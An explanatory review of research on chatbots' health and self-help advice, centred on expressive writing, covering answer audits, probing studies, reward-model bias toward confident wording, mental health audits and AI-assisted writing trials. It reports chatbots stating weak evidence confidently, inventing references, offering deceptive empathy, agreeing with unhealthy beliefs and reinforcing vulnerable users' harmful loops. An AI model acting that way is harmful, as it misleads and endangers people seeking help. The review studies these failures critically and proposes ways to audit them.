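Nicholas Tiller and colleagues tested chatbots' answers to health questions rather than their summaries. In February 2025, they asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026). Experts called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson without professional guidance to use an ineffective treatment or come to harm.

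By that standard, 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Experts rated 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The answers sounded confident throughout and contained few caveats. Only Meta AI refused any questions, one about anabolic steroids and one about alternative cancer treatments.

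These figures are a poor guide to the answers someone with low mood would get today. The researchers designed the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* gives the example of asking how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits, which assumes that there are some. Mental health was not among the topics. The models are also nearly two years old, and developers have replaced them several times.

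Open-ended questions, the kind people usually ask when they want help, produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Expressive writing has more in common with nutrition, because both have a large popular literature and bad advice about them seldom looks dangerous, though the study can't show that these features made the answers worse.

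Ordinary questions seem to produce fewer problematic answers, but still many. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, an August 2026 study on a skin condition, cites research by Draelos and colleagues on patients' requests for medical advice. In that research, the share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, both in versions that are now old.

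Studies of newer models have asked different questions, so they don't show how far the five chatbots have improved. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (November 2026) found something inaccurate or misleading in 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and none was potentially harmful. But in *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* (August 2026), all five chatbots tested gave some potentially harmful content across 290 answers to questions about vegetarian and vegan nutrition.

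Chatbots still invent references. In the rosacea study, 18% to 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references and 10% to 58% of DeepSeek-V3.2's did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which avoids the error but leaves readers with no sources to check.

### Whether models register how strong the evidence is

A model might overstate weak evidence because it doesn't represent the weakness internally, or because it does but its wording doesn't reflect it. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in 22 open-weight models. Anyone can download such models, so researchers can examine the numbers they compute while processing text. The models had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, which are the numbers set during training. Six had extra medical training,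 and four had training in step-by-step reasoning.

The five-step test used 20,611 one-sentence clinical claims, each graded high, moderate, low or very low for the strength of its evidence.

1. Feed a claim to the model and record its activations, a long list of numbers, at the last word in each layer of the model.
2. Using 14,425 claims with known grades, find the weights that best predict the grade from those numbers. This is a linear probe, so called because it only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.
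3. Choose the layer where the probe works best on a second set of claims.
4. Test the probe on 3,093 claims that it has not seen before.
5. Separately, ask the model itself to grade the evidence for the same 3,093 claims.

The probe gives each claim four probabilities, one for each grade. They combine into a single score,

s = 1 × p(very low) + 2 × p(low) + 3 × p(moderate) + 4 × p(high)

With probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, the score is 2.2, slightly above "low".

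The main measure of success was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen claim with a particular grade above a randomly chosen claim without it. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The median model averaged 71.8% across the four grades, and all 22 models averaged between 69.5% and 75.7%.

The median model stated the right grade 22.2% of the time, or 21.8% after seeing eight worked examples, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Without examples, six models gave no usable grades because they nearly always repeated one answer or did not follow the format. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that models carry a signal of evidence strength that does not appear in their answers.

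### Problems with the answer key

Comparing accuracy exaggerates the gap between the probe and the models. The probe identified the right grade about 47% of the time, roughly 25 percentage points more often than the models did. But 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims were graded "low", so answering "low" every time would score 48.5%, higher than the typical probe. The probe was trained on thousands of graded claims and could learn how common each grade was, while the models were shown eight at most.

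Ranking is a fairer test because knowing which grade is common doesn't help. The probe's scores had a correlation of 0.34 with the true grades, compared with −0.03 for the models' stated grades without examples and 0.08 with examples. So the gap is real, but the probe ranks only moderately well.

The true grades are themselves doubtful. About 96% came from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of trial reports. Its claims were graded by how their trials ranked on an automatic risk-of-bias score, and a sentence about a trial's result may contain few clues to that ranking. The study also had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether a doctor would have graded the sentences any better.

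About three-quarters of the "high" grades belong to medical practices that later trials overturned, and they reflect how strong the evidence had seemed before those trials. A model that answered "very low" because it recognised that a practice had been discredited would lose a point. There were too few of these claims to explain the overall failure, but they show how poorly the answer key matched what a patient would want to know.

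### A signal made of words

Tayebi Arasteh's own checks count against interpreting the probe's success as a sign that the models encode how strong the evidence is but don't express it. A program that only counted words and word fragments reached 78.9%, well above the typical probe. Adding the models' activations to the word counts did not improve the result for any of the 22 models.

Word counts can predict the grades here because claims from different sources differ in both style and grade. Nearly all the "very low" claims came from the trial database, while most of the "high" ones came from the list of overturned practices. A program can therefore get many grades right by recognising where a sentence came from. Among claims from a single source, the probe still did better than chance, but its median fell to 59.9%.

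A probe that detects evidence strength itself should also work on claims graded by a different organisation. Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on two of the three grading systems and tested them on the third. They reached 52.0%, no better than probes trained on shuffled grades. Results for new medical topics ranged from 38.7% for excessive drinking, worse than guessing, to 100% for heart disease, where the probe was probably just detecting the source.

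Tayebi Arasteh also shifted the activations of six models in the direction that the probe associated with stronger evidence. This changed the certainty of the output no more than a shift in a random direction did. The clearest signal also came from the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which would be odd if the signal reflected medical knowledge.

The study therefore gives little reason to think that these models contain a hidden judgement of the evidence. It also gives people a reason to distrust an open-weight model's answer about how strong the evidence for a claim is. The leading commercial models might do better, but Tayebi Arasteh couldn't test them this way because their developers don't release the weights. The evidence for expressive writing may also be easier to judge, since a model can draw on several published meta-analyses instead of one sentence about an unfamiliar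 trial.

### People overclaim too

Models learn from text that people wrote, and people overstated the benefits of expressive writing long before chatbots existed, as Baikie and Wilhelm did with the 1986 experiment. Two current web pages show how such overstatement works. They contain wording that a model could learn from, but they are not evidence about the technique.

| Claim on the page | What the cited research shows |
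|---|---|
| GoodTherapy: expressive writing approaches "can be nearly as effective as traditional psychotherapy" for trauma survivors | A benefit over waiting of 0.43 for expressive writing and 0.78 for psychotherapy |
| GoodTherapy: writing reduced depression scores "by an average of 30% over 8 weeks" | No matching study in the page's reference list |
| GoodTherapy: journaling can lower cortisol, a stress hormone, "by up to 23%" | No matching study in the page's reference list |
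| Simply Psychology: expressive writing "can be widely implemented in clinical practice" | Trials only in healthy people and people with mild symptoms |
| Simply Psychology: expressive writing is "a robust and flexible intervention" | No significant difference between most versions, in comparisons that may have been too small to find one |

An article on "journal therapy" from GoodTherapy, a directory of therapists, correctly quotes effect sizes of 0.43 for expressive writing and 0.78 for psychotherapy, then calls them nearly equal, although the first is 55% of the second. The article also quotes 0.81 for enhanced writing, which does match psychotherapy, but most of the trials behind that figure came from the treatment's developers. It gives no figure for neutral writing, which did nearly as well as expressive writing.

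A 30% fall in depression scores means little without a comparison group. The article also uses evidence from other treatments, such as the study of exposure therapy for children with severe temper outbursts that opens its section on who can benefit. Its reference list includes Abu-Odah and colleagues' review of cancer patients, but the text doesn't mention that the review found no benefit for anxiety or depression. The article recommends writing three or four times a week, but most trials had three to five sessions in total.

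The article does warn that writing can cause temporary distress, and advises against using it to replace treatment. Simply Psychology is more careful still, listing the lack of diagnosed patients as a limitation of Guo's meta-analysis and mentioning that Reinhold and colleagues found no benefit. But the page's conclusion calls expressive writing "an effective intervention" without repeating either point, so readers who skip to the conclusion miss these limits. Most of the models also left out limits when they summarised abstracts.

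These two pages can't show how common such overstatement is, and no study here traced a chatbot's answer to a page like them. Tiller and colleagues suspect that training data plays a part. They point out that it includes forums and social media, and that its scientific content is mostly freely available papers, which are only 30% to 50% of the published total. If so, a model's training data may include many favorable articles about journaling for every meta-analysis. That could help explain why the models in Flathers and colleagues' audit used the phrase "evidence-based" far more often than they mentioned a meta-analysis.

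Chatbots may now also be influencing the text they learn from. GoodTherapy's reference list attributes the trauma meta-analysis to the wrong authors, a mistake that both people and chatbots make, and nothing on the page shows which made it. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Assertive words did not become correspondingly more common, which fits the idea that models remove caution when they polish a text. The timing alone doesn't prove that models caused the drop, and machine learning is an unusual field. But if models do remove hedges, later models will learn from text with fewer of them.

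### What training rewards

Popular articles can't explain why a model broadens an abstract that is in its prompt. Another possible cause is the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

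1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If confident wording adds 0.5 to any answer's score, people will prefer the confident version of two otherwise equal answers 62% of the time. A chatbot can collect that 0.5 on every question without getting anything more right, so training would push it towards confident wording.

There is good evidence that people's ratings contain this bias. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive answers were and found that people preferred the more assertive ones, and that assertiveness distorted their judgement of errors. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a bias against uncertain language in the data that developers use for preference training.

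Reward models learn the bias toward confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached either a high or a low confidence score to the same answer, and every reward model it tested favoured the high-confidence version. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), an unbiased reward model should rank a direct correct answer to a factual question highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All the reward models in the study preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy in picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer contained a hedge.

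*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, reports that reward models scored plain statements above statements with words that stress certainty, and gave hedged statements negative scores. By that ranking, "writing reduces anxiety" would score higher than both "writing definitely reduces anxiety" and "writing may slightly reduce anxiety in some people". Models often produced this kind of unqualified general statement when they summarised abstracts.

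People may also reward advice that gives them something to do. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) asked people in urban India to compare medical chatbots. Many expected advice to end in a treatment and repeatedly took advice to rest as doing nothing. One asked why anyone would take time off work to see a doctor and go home without a tablet. Similarly, waiting a few weeks may be sound advice after a breakup, but a writing exercise feels more like help. Preferences in the study differed sharply with education, so a developer's choice of raters could matter.

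Users' dislike of hedges may be reasonable. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes two experiments with language models. Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges made people less willing to act on an answer but made their own final answers more accurate. Xu and colleagues found that people playing a word game were more satisfied with plain advice than with advice that contained hedges or emphasis. In both experiments, the hedges appeared whether or not the answer was right, so they couldn't help people tell good advice from bad. People might judge more informative hedges differently.

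There is less evidence on whether this training has made chatbots overclaim. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* offers what it calls preliminary evidence that preference training makes models more assertive. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* says that models without such training tended to use emphatic language less. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest preference training as an explanation for their results. They note that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, broadened claims less than other new models, but one model is weak support for that explanation.

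Anthropic also trains the Claude models on preferences, yet they stayed closest to the abstracts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model in the table that improved when told to avoid inaccuracies. Preference training may encourage overclaiming without making it inevitable, and what developers reward probably matters more than whether they use the method. Settling the question for self-help would require comparing the same model's answers about techniques such as expressive writing before and after preference training, which none of these studies did.

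## Sound techniques given to the wrong person or in the wrong form

A chatbot can describe the evidence for expressive writing accurately and still give bad advice. It may not know enough about the person to tell whether the exercise suits them. It may also change the exercise by replying to what they write, since people in the trials wrote in private and got no reply.

### Advice that doesn't fit the person

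In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) observed seven peer counsellors from an online support platform for 18 months. The counsellors, all trained in cognitive behavioural therapy, wrote prompts for language models to follow that therapy's principles, used the models to counsel themselves in 110 sessions, and met weekly to discuss what went wrong. The researchers also had a model write the counsellor's replies for 27 public transcripts of sessions with human counsellors, and three licensed psychologists reviewed the resulting conversations.

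From the discussions and reviews, Iftikhar and colleagues drew up a list of 15 ethical risks.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Poor adaptation to the person | Rigid use of one method; disregard for the person's own experience |
| Poor collaboration | Long replies that crowd the client out; ready-made solutions that leave no room for reflection; agreement with unhealthy beliefs; wrongly blaming clients for their own distress |
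| Deceptive empathy | Phrases such as "I understand"; posing as a companion |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
| Poor safety and crisis management | Greater danger for users who can't spot mistakes; weak responses to crises; failure to refer people to experts; breaking off when a sensitive subject comes up |

The top row matters most for self-help advice. In several sessions, the model labelled completely different thoughts "black-and-white thinking", a standard term in cognitive behavioural therapy. One psychologist complained of "oversimplified and irrelevant template advice". In another session, a client was sad because they had hurt their mother by breaking family rules. The model replied that their worth didn't depend on anyone else's words or actions, which might comfort many people but had little to do with the problem. A peer counsellor added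 that the model kept offering advice "when advice wasn't even needed".

Iftikhar and colleagues collected examples without counting how often each problem occurred, and nobody reviewed the human counsellors' replies in the same way. The clients in the 27 transcripts had been talking to a human, so the model never got answers to any questions it asked. The models were also old, with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.2 among the newest. The list of problems is most useful as a guide to what to look for in a current model.

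### Vulnerable users and longer conversations

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. The audit appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August. A language model played the user, with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or a strong fear of abandonment. Each simulated user also had one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed, getting reassurance or winning approval for something risky. With three runs of each combination, that made

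5 × 6 × 9 × 3 = 810 conversations

of up to ten exchanges each. Another model scored the chatbot's replies from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful).

To check the scores, 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of individual exchanges. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the model's scores and 0.41 with each other's. This suggests that the automatic scores are about as reliable as one clinician's opinion, and that neither is very reliable on this task.

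Replies were most concerning when the user had psychosis or mania, less so with depression or fear of abandonment, and least with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Simulated users in good mental health, with the same six aims, received significantly less concerning replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02, almost the lowest possible score. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Because Claude models had also played the user and done the scoring, the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, and Claude's average rose to 1.9. They compared this with GPT-5's result from the original audit, so Claude's lead may be smaller than it looks.

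Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that chatbot replies that seem kind individually can reinforce what keeps a person unwell. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), the preprint of their audit, describes how this might happen in depression. The person voices hopelessness, and the chatbot treats their withdrawal from other people as understandable. The person feels understood and withdraws further, the chatbot sympathises again, and the hopelessness becomes entrenched. The audit didn't test writing exercises, but one could become part of the same loop if a chatbot praised each night's essay about a breakup and asked the writer to go deeper.

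Scores rose as conversations went on, faster with mania and psychosis than with depression. The rise may have come from the simulated users pushing harder in later messages, since they were told to provoke a failure, rather than from the length of the conversations. When the researchers used a calmer version of the message just before the first seriously concerning reply, the chatbot's answer became much less concerning.

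They also rewrote that first concerning reply and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored 0.41 points lower on a ten-point scale than in the unchanged version. The improvement was small, but it came from changing one message and showed no clear sign of fading.

The audit was a stress test, so the University of Oxford warns against using the results to estimate how often such replies occur in ordinary use. Real conversations can also be much longer. In *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*, the therapist who writes as epachesky points out that people who rely on chatbots for support may talk to them for hours every day. Someone might mention a nightmare only on the third evening, long after the chatbot has recommended an exercise. A check at the start is therefore a minimum, and the chatbot has to change its advice when the person reveals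 something new.

### One request, three people

Suppose three people send a chatbot the same message: "I've been feeling awful lately. Would it help to write about it?" The right answer depends on things that none of them has mentioned, so the chatbot should ask before it recommends anything:

> What's been going on, and is it still happening? Do you find yourself going over it again and again? Have you had nightmares or flashbacks, or any thoughts of ending your life?

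The first person is a student with exams in three weeks and not enough money. She sleeps badly before tests but has none of the other problems. She can try the exercise more or less as researchers tested it:

> You could try setting a timer for 15 minutes on three or four days and writing about what's worrying you most and how you feel about it. Nobody needs to read it, including me. You may feel a bit worse straight afterwards, and it probably won't make a lasting difference to your mood, so I wouldn't let it replace sleep, exercise or asking about financial help.

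The second is a man whose girlfriend left six weeks ago. He rereads her messages every night, trying to work out what he did wrong. He has no thoughts of suicide.

> I'd hold off on writing about the breakup for now. You already go over it every night, and writing may keep you stuck. For the next week, you could spend a few minutes each evening noting what you did that day and two things you'll do tomorrow. If you still want to write about your feelings later, I'd suggest keeping it to a few short sessions and not treating the pain as a problem you have to solve. If you've felt low on most days for two weeks or more, I'd encourage you to talk to a doctor or therapist too.

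The third is a woman who was in a car crash five months ago. She has nightmares about it and hasn't driven since. She isn't suicidal either.

> I wouldn't start by writing about the crash on your own. Nightmares and avoiding driving this long afterwards can be signs of post-traumatic stress disorder, so I'd suggest asking a doctor or psychologist for an assessment. If you do have it, you could ask whether written exposure therapy is available near you. It's a short treatment in which you write about the event with a therapist's support.

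If any of them had mentioned thoughts of suicide, the chatbot should have dropped the subject of writing and helped them reach a crisis line or emergency service.

The evidence behind the three answers is uneven. The man's answer relies mainly on one trial of 90 separated adults, but two other trials found that brooders benefited from expressive writing. Its remark about pain is based on the acceptance instructions that Rude and colleagues tested, which helped mainly the students who wrote a lot. He would lose very little by keeping a plain diary if the advice turned out to be wrong, so it is a reasonable place to start. The woman's answer is the best supported, because a clinician can find out what she has and offer a treatment that has done well in trials.

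Asking also has drawbacks. A question about suicide may startle the student who only wanted a study-season tip, and some people will leave before they answer. A chatbot could soften the question by explaining that it asks everyone. It can't guess instead, because the original message was identical in all three cases. Chatbots asked for detail only about half as often as therapists did in Scholich and colleagues' comparison, so many would presumably have gone straight to the advice.

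### What a reply could help or spoil

Even the student, who suits the exercise, may end up doing a different one from the one she was told about if she types her essay into the chat window, because the chatbot will reply. Whether a reply matters depends on why writing helps, which researchers haven't settled. Each of the main explanations suggests how a reply could help and how it could do harm.

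| If writing helps by… | A reply could help by… | A reply could spoil it by… |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing thoughts the person has held back | Drawing out more of them | Making the person write for a reader |
| Turning events into a story that makes sense | Asking about a gap in the account | Supplying the story ready-made |
| Facing a painful memory until it hurts less | Encouraging the person to stay with it | Comforting them so quickly that they stop |
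| Giving practice in handling strong feelings | Suggesting a way to handle them | Doing the calming for them |

Some evidence supports the top row. *Examining Input Modalities and Visual Feedback Designs in Mobile Expressive Writing* (2024) cites a study in which people disclosed more emotion to a responsive chatbot than in a document. But in an earlier experiment, writing about traumas people had already discussed helped as much as writing about secret ones, so more disclosure doesn't necessarily mean more benefit.

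A chatbot could do the most good or the most harm when it helps people make sense of events. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) studied a tool in which people write for 10 to 15 minutes, following instructions adapted from expressive writing, and an AI then reframes what they wrote. The tool could help people faster if they benefit from having a kinder account of what happened, but it takes away the part that helps if they benefit from the work of building that account. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) argues that reappraising one's own thoughts is risky to automate because it requires self-reflection, autonomy and problem-solving.

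In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, people wrote for 15 minutes about a current stressful event. Some then received a reply, apparently from another participant, that either offered emotional support or helped them see the event differently. Others got no reply. According to the paper's subtitle, replies encouraging a new view could reduce distress, while emotional support did about as much as saying nothing. If the same holds for chatbots, sympathy alone adds little, yet they offer it more reliably than anything else. About 90% of the chatbot replies that Notsu and colleagues coded acknowledged the person's feelings or called them understandable.

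Too much comfort could also undo any benefit from facing a painful memory. epachesky quotes a clinician who reviewed AI conversations in another test and found that the AI "kept patients in their comfort zone". However, *Exploring the use of AI text-to-image generation to downregulate negative emotions* cites research in which unsupervised writing raised distress, sometimes so much that patients gave up their treatment. A chatbot could suggest stopping before that point, if the person told it how they felt.

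For someone who ruminates, writing to a chatbot may be worse than writing in a notebook, because a chatbot can reply with follow-up questions, even in the middle of the night. Friends who repeatedly go over the same problem together can feel close and supported while their mood gets worse, a pattern psychologists call co-rumination.

### A large effect in cancer survivors

The most impressive result for writing with AI comes from *AI‐Enhanced Versus Clinician‐Guided Expressive Writing* (2026), a trial registered in China. Researchers randomly assigned 120 cancer survivors to four weeks of expressive writing with AI support, four weeks of expressive writing with a clinician's online guidance, or usual care.

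| Outcome | AI support against usual care (d) | Clinician guidance against usual care (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Anxiety | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Taken at face value, an effect size of 0.92 is very large for a writing exercise. If 20 in 100 people would respond without the exercise, it means about 33 extra responders per 100, compared with about 1 for the pooled estimate of 0.03. But the two estimates come from very different tests.

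| | AI-supported writing | Pooled trials of unguided writing (Reinhold and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 120 cancer survivors in three groups | 4,009 physically healthy adults |
| Help with the writing | AI or clinician | None |
| Comparison | Usual care | Mostly neutral writing |
| Length of programme | Four weeks | 3.8 sessions on average |
| Timing | Last follow-up after one month | About six months on average |
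| Benefit for depression | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The sample is small, so chance could have affected the result a lot. If the 111 people who finished were split evenly between the groups, each had 37, and the 95% interval around 0.92 runs from roughly 0.44 to 1.40. Even 0.44 would be a worthwhile benefit. But striking results from small trials often shrink when someone repeats the trial, as Smyth's early average for expressive writing did once larger collections of trials appeared.

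The comparison probably explains part of the gap. People in usual care knew that they had received nothing extra, while the others had four weeks of activity and attention, and everyone rated their own mood. In trials with trauma survivors, even neutral writing beat a waiting list by 0.37. If usual care in this trial was about as weak a comparison, and neutral writing would have helped as much, the advantage left for the AI programme would be

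0.92 − 0.37 = 0.55

This is a rough guess because it applies a figure for trauma symptoms to depression. Still, it suggests that the choice of comparison group doesn't fully explain the result. Something about the programme may have helped, or the result may have been due to chance.

It can't show that the AI helped, because no group did the same writing without support. Other cancer research gives little reason to credit the writing alone. Abu-Odah and colleagues' review found no benefit for anxiety or depression. *Efficacy of expressive helping in adult hematologic cancer patients* reports a trial in stem cell transplant recipients, in which expressive writing alone did little or nothing compared with neutral writing. Participants had fewer symptoms only if they also wrote something to support other patients. So support or a sense of purpose may matter more than putting feelings into words,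 and an AI might provide some of that. Four weeks of attention from a person or a machine may also help, whatever the participants write.

The abstract describes the AI and clinician versions as comparable for depression and anxiety. Their effects on depression differed by 0.06, but because the groups were so small, the interval around that difference runs from about 0.40 in the AI's favour to 0.52 in the clinician's. Ruling out a difference of 0.2 would take around 400 people in each group. The clinicians did clearly better on one outcome, reducing fear of the cancer progressing by 0.62 more than the AI did. That fear may be the main reason many survivors seek help.

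An effect size means little unless we know what it was measured against. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults who used a chatbot built for mental health, and reported that depression fell within ten weeks, with an effect size of 0.93. They had no comparison group, so this figure, unlike the 0.92 for cancer survivors, includes whatever improvement would have happened anyway.

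A further trial won't show what the AI adds, because it again has no group that writes unaided. In the trial, listed on the clinical trials website Tundra Space (2026), 100 people having chemotherapy receive either AI-assisted expressive writing or routine care. A better model is *Efficacy of a Web-Based, Crowdsourced Peer-To-Peer Cognitive Reappraisal Platform for Depression*. Its control group described their stressful situations and negative thoughts on a matched website, with the same instructions, but received no replies. Replacing the human replies with a chatbot's would directly test what the AI adds.

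### Talking to a chatbot instead of writing

Several experiments have compared a chatbot conversation with ordinary journaling. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), about 400 people either wrote journal entries or had three conversations of about five minutes each with a chatbot. They were happier after the conversations. The reported test result, t(399) = 5.32, converts to an effect of about half a standard deviation if the groups were equal in size:

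d ≈ 2 × 5.32 / √399 = 0.53

The chatbot's advantage over journaling was largest for the most negative topics. This may be due as much to the short-term effects of writing as to the chatbot. Mood usually drops right after people write about something painful, so a comparison made then counts a temporary side effect against journaling. The researchers would have had to ask again weeks later to find out which was better for people.

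Another experiment used a subject closer to the breakup. The Singapore Management University reports that participants described frustrating experiences with other people, once for ten minutes to a chatbot called My AI and once in a Word document. The participants were 150 university students, according to PsyPost's *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests*. Anger, fear and frustration fell more with the chatbot, but sadness and stress didn't differ between the two. Someone who is furious with an ex may therefore get more from the chatbot than someone who is only sad.

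Results for repeated use are less encouraging. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, self-esteem fell among people who had regular friendly chats with an AI and rose among people who kept a journal. Other emotional outcomes did not differ significantly. The self-esteem result came from an exploratory analysis, and such analyses tend to produce chance findings. It is therefore more a reason to run a longer trial than to avoid chatbots.

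How a chatbot replies also seems to matter. *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025) reports a pilot trial with 60 Afghan women in three groups. One group talked to GPT-4 that had been instructed to listen supportively, another talked to GPT-4 without those instructions, and the third was on a waiting list. Anxiety and depression fell more in the first group than in either of the others. The trial didn't test a writing exercise, and the groups were very small. But if a few lines of instructions can change the outcome that much, a good result with one chatbot doesn't show that another will work.

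### Questions or suggested sentences

Bui and colleagues' gratitude study used GPT-4o for both kinds of AI help, and everyone wrote for at least 15 minutes. In one version, after 20 seconds without typing, a question appeared at the side of the screen, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby. In the other, the model offered after one second to finish the sentence. When a participant typed "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying", it suggested "thank you for always being there for me."

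Both positive and negative feelings rose overall. Suggestions raised positive mood more than questions did, so the balance of good over bad feelings improved a little with suggestions but not with questions. People who accepted more suggestions liked the tool better and felt less in control of what they had written, though people who cared less about the task may simply have accepted more.

Participants did all of this in one sitting. Of the 612 people who began, the analysis covers 401, and 89 of those left out had submitted no text. The study had no group that wrote unaided, so it can't show that either kind of help is better than none. Its subject was also a pleasant one. A suggested stock phrase of thanks does little harm in a letter to a father, but in an essay about his death, the same feature would be suggesting what the writer feels.

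### What a chatbot can claim about its own version

Many AI journaling tools exist. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) found 13 studies of journaling support among the 45 it classified. There is much less evidence that these tools improve mental health, as *Monitoring students’ well-being through journal analysis*, the protocol for a German study, acknowledges. *The 6 Best AI Journaling Apps for Mental Wellness (2026)* (2026), from Rosebud, a company that sells such a tool, advises readers to distrust any app, including Rosebud's own, that presents the benefits of AI journaling as established.

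A chatbot can fairly say that some people feel better immediately after talking to one, and that its questions may make it easier to get started. It could also tell a cancer survivor that a structured programme of AI-supported writing may reduce depression and anxiety over a few weeks, though the evidence is of low certainty. It has no grounds for saying that its own version works better than writing alone or as well as seeing a therapist. Four decades of expressive writing trials do not support conversations with a chatbot either, because they tested writing that nobody answered, and even that had little lasting effect on depressive symptoms.

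For the student with exams, an honest offer might be:

> In most trials, people wrote on paper and kept it to themselves, and you could do the exercise that way. If a blank page puts you off, I can ask you questions as you go. That's a different exercise, and nobody knows yet whether my questions make it work better or worse.

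## How to test and improve the match between advice and evidence

No published audit seems to have measured whether chatbots recommend self-help exercises in proportion to the evidence. The largest audit of chatbots' mental health advice, by Flathers and colleagues, left out exercises such as journaling and didn't mark answers right or wrong. An audit of self-help advice would need an answer key and separate scores for what a chatbot recommends and how it describes the benefit.

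### Designing the audit

1. Draw up a fixed list of about 20 techniques, including one or two that failed in trials, such as single-session debriefing. For each, at least two reviewers record the size of the benefit, the certainty of the evidence, the comparison condition, the people tested and the format tested. They publish this table before anyone collects answers, so they can't adjust it afterwards.
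2. Write messages of the kind people really send, such as "I've been low since my breakup, what can I do?"
3. Send every message to every model several times, in a new conversation each time.
4. Code three things separately: which techniques the answer recommends, how it words their benefits, and whether they fit the person.
5. In another new conversation, ask the model directly how large the benefit of each technique is and how certain the evidence is.

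Other projects have worked out parts of this. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of how models handle high-risk conversations, bases its simulated patients on accounts from people who have lived through such problems. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) takes its questions from Cochrane reviews published in mid-2026, writes a version of each for three kinds of user, and uses ordinary chat interfaces instead of special research modes. An audit of everyday advice should also use ordinary interfaces, since that is where people ask for it.

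Some test messages should name a technique ("Would journaling help me?"), because in Flathers and colleagues' audit, narrow questions drew many more recommendations of meditation apps than open ones.

Sending 20 messages to each of ten models, five times per message, would produce 1,000 answers, or 100 per model. If a model recommends expressive writing in half of its answers, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. The true margin is somewhat wider because the five answers to the same message tend to be similar.

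### Coding the answers

Choice is the easiest to code. Coders note whether each technique appears and how near the top of the answer it comes.

For wording, they need a scale that covers both size and certainty. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2019), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, provide one in the form of standard phrases for authors of systematic reviews. These are the main ones for a treatment meant to reduce symptoms:

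| Size of effect | High certainty | Moderate certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | results in a large reduction | probably results in a large reduction | may result in a large reduction |
| Moderate | reduces | probably reduces | may reduce |
| Small but important | reduces slightly | probably reduces slightly | may reduce slightly |
| Trivial or none | results in little to no difference | probably results in little to no difference | may result in little to no difference |

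When certainty is very low, the recommended wording is that the evidence is very uncertain, whatever the size of the effect.

Coders can match each of a chatbot's claims to the nearest cell. "This will help you heal" belongs in the top left, and "it might take the edge off" near the bottom right. They then score size from 0 (trivial) to 3 (large) and certainty from 1 (very low) to 4 (high).

Software could do part of this. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes a prompt that makes a model list the hedges in a sentence, such as "highly likely" or "doubt that". But "may help a lot" and "may help a little" contain the same hedge, so coders would still have to judge the size of the promised benefit. Searching for boasts about research would also miss much of the exaggeration. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which measures exaggeration in scientific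 claims, found that claims that were more overstated used words like "guaranteed" and "completely" more often, but words like "demonstrate" slightly less often.

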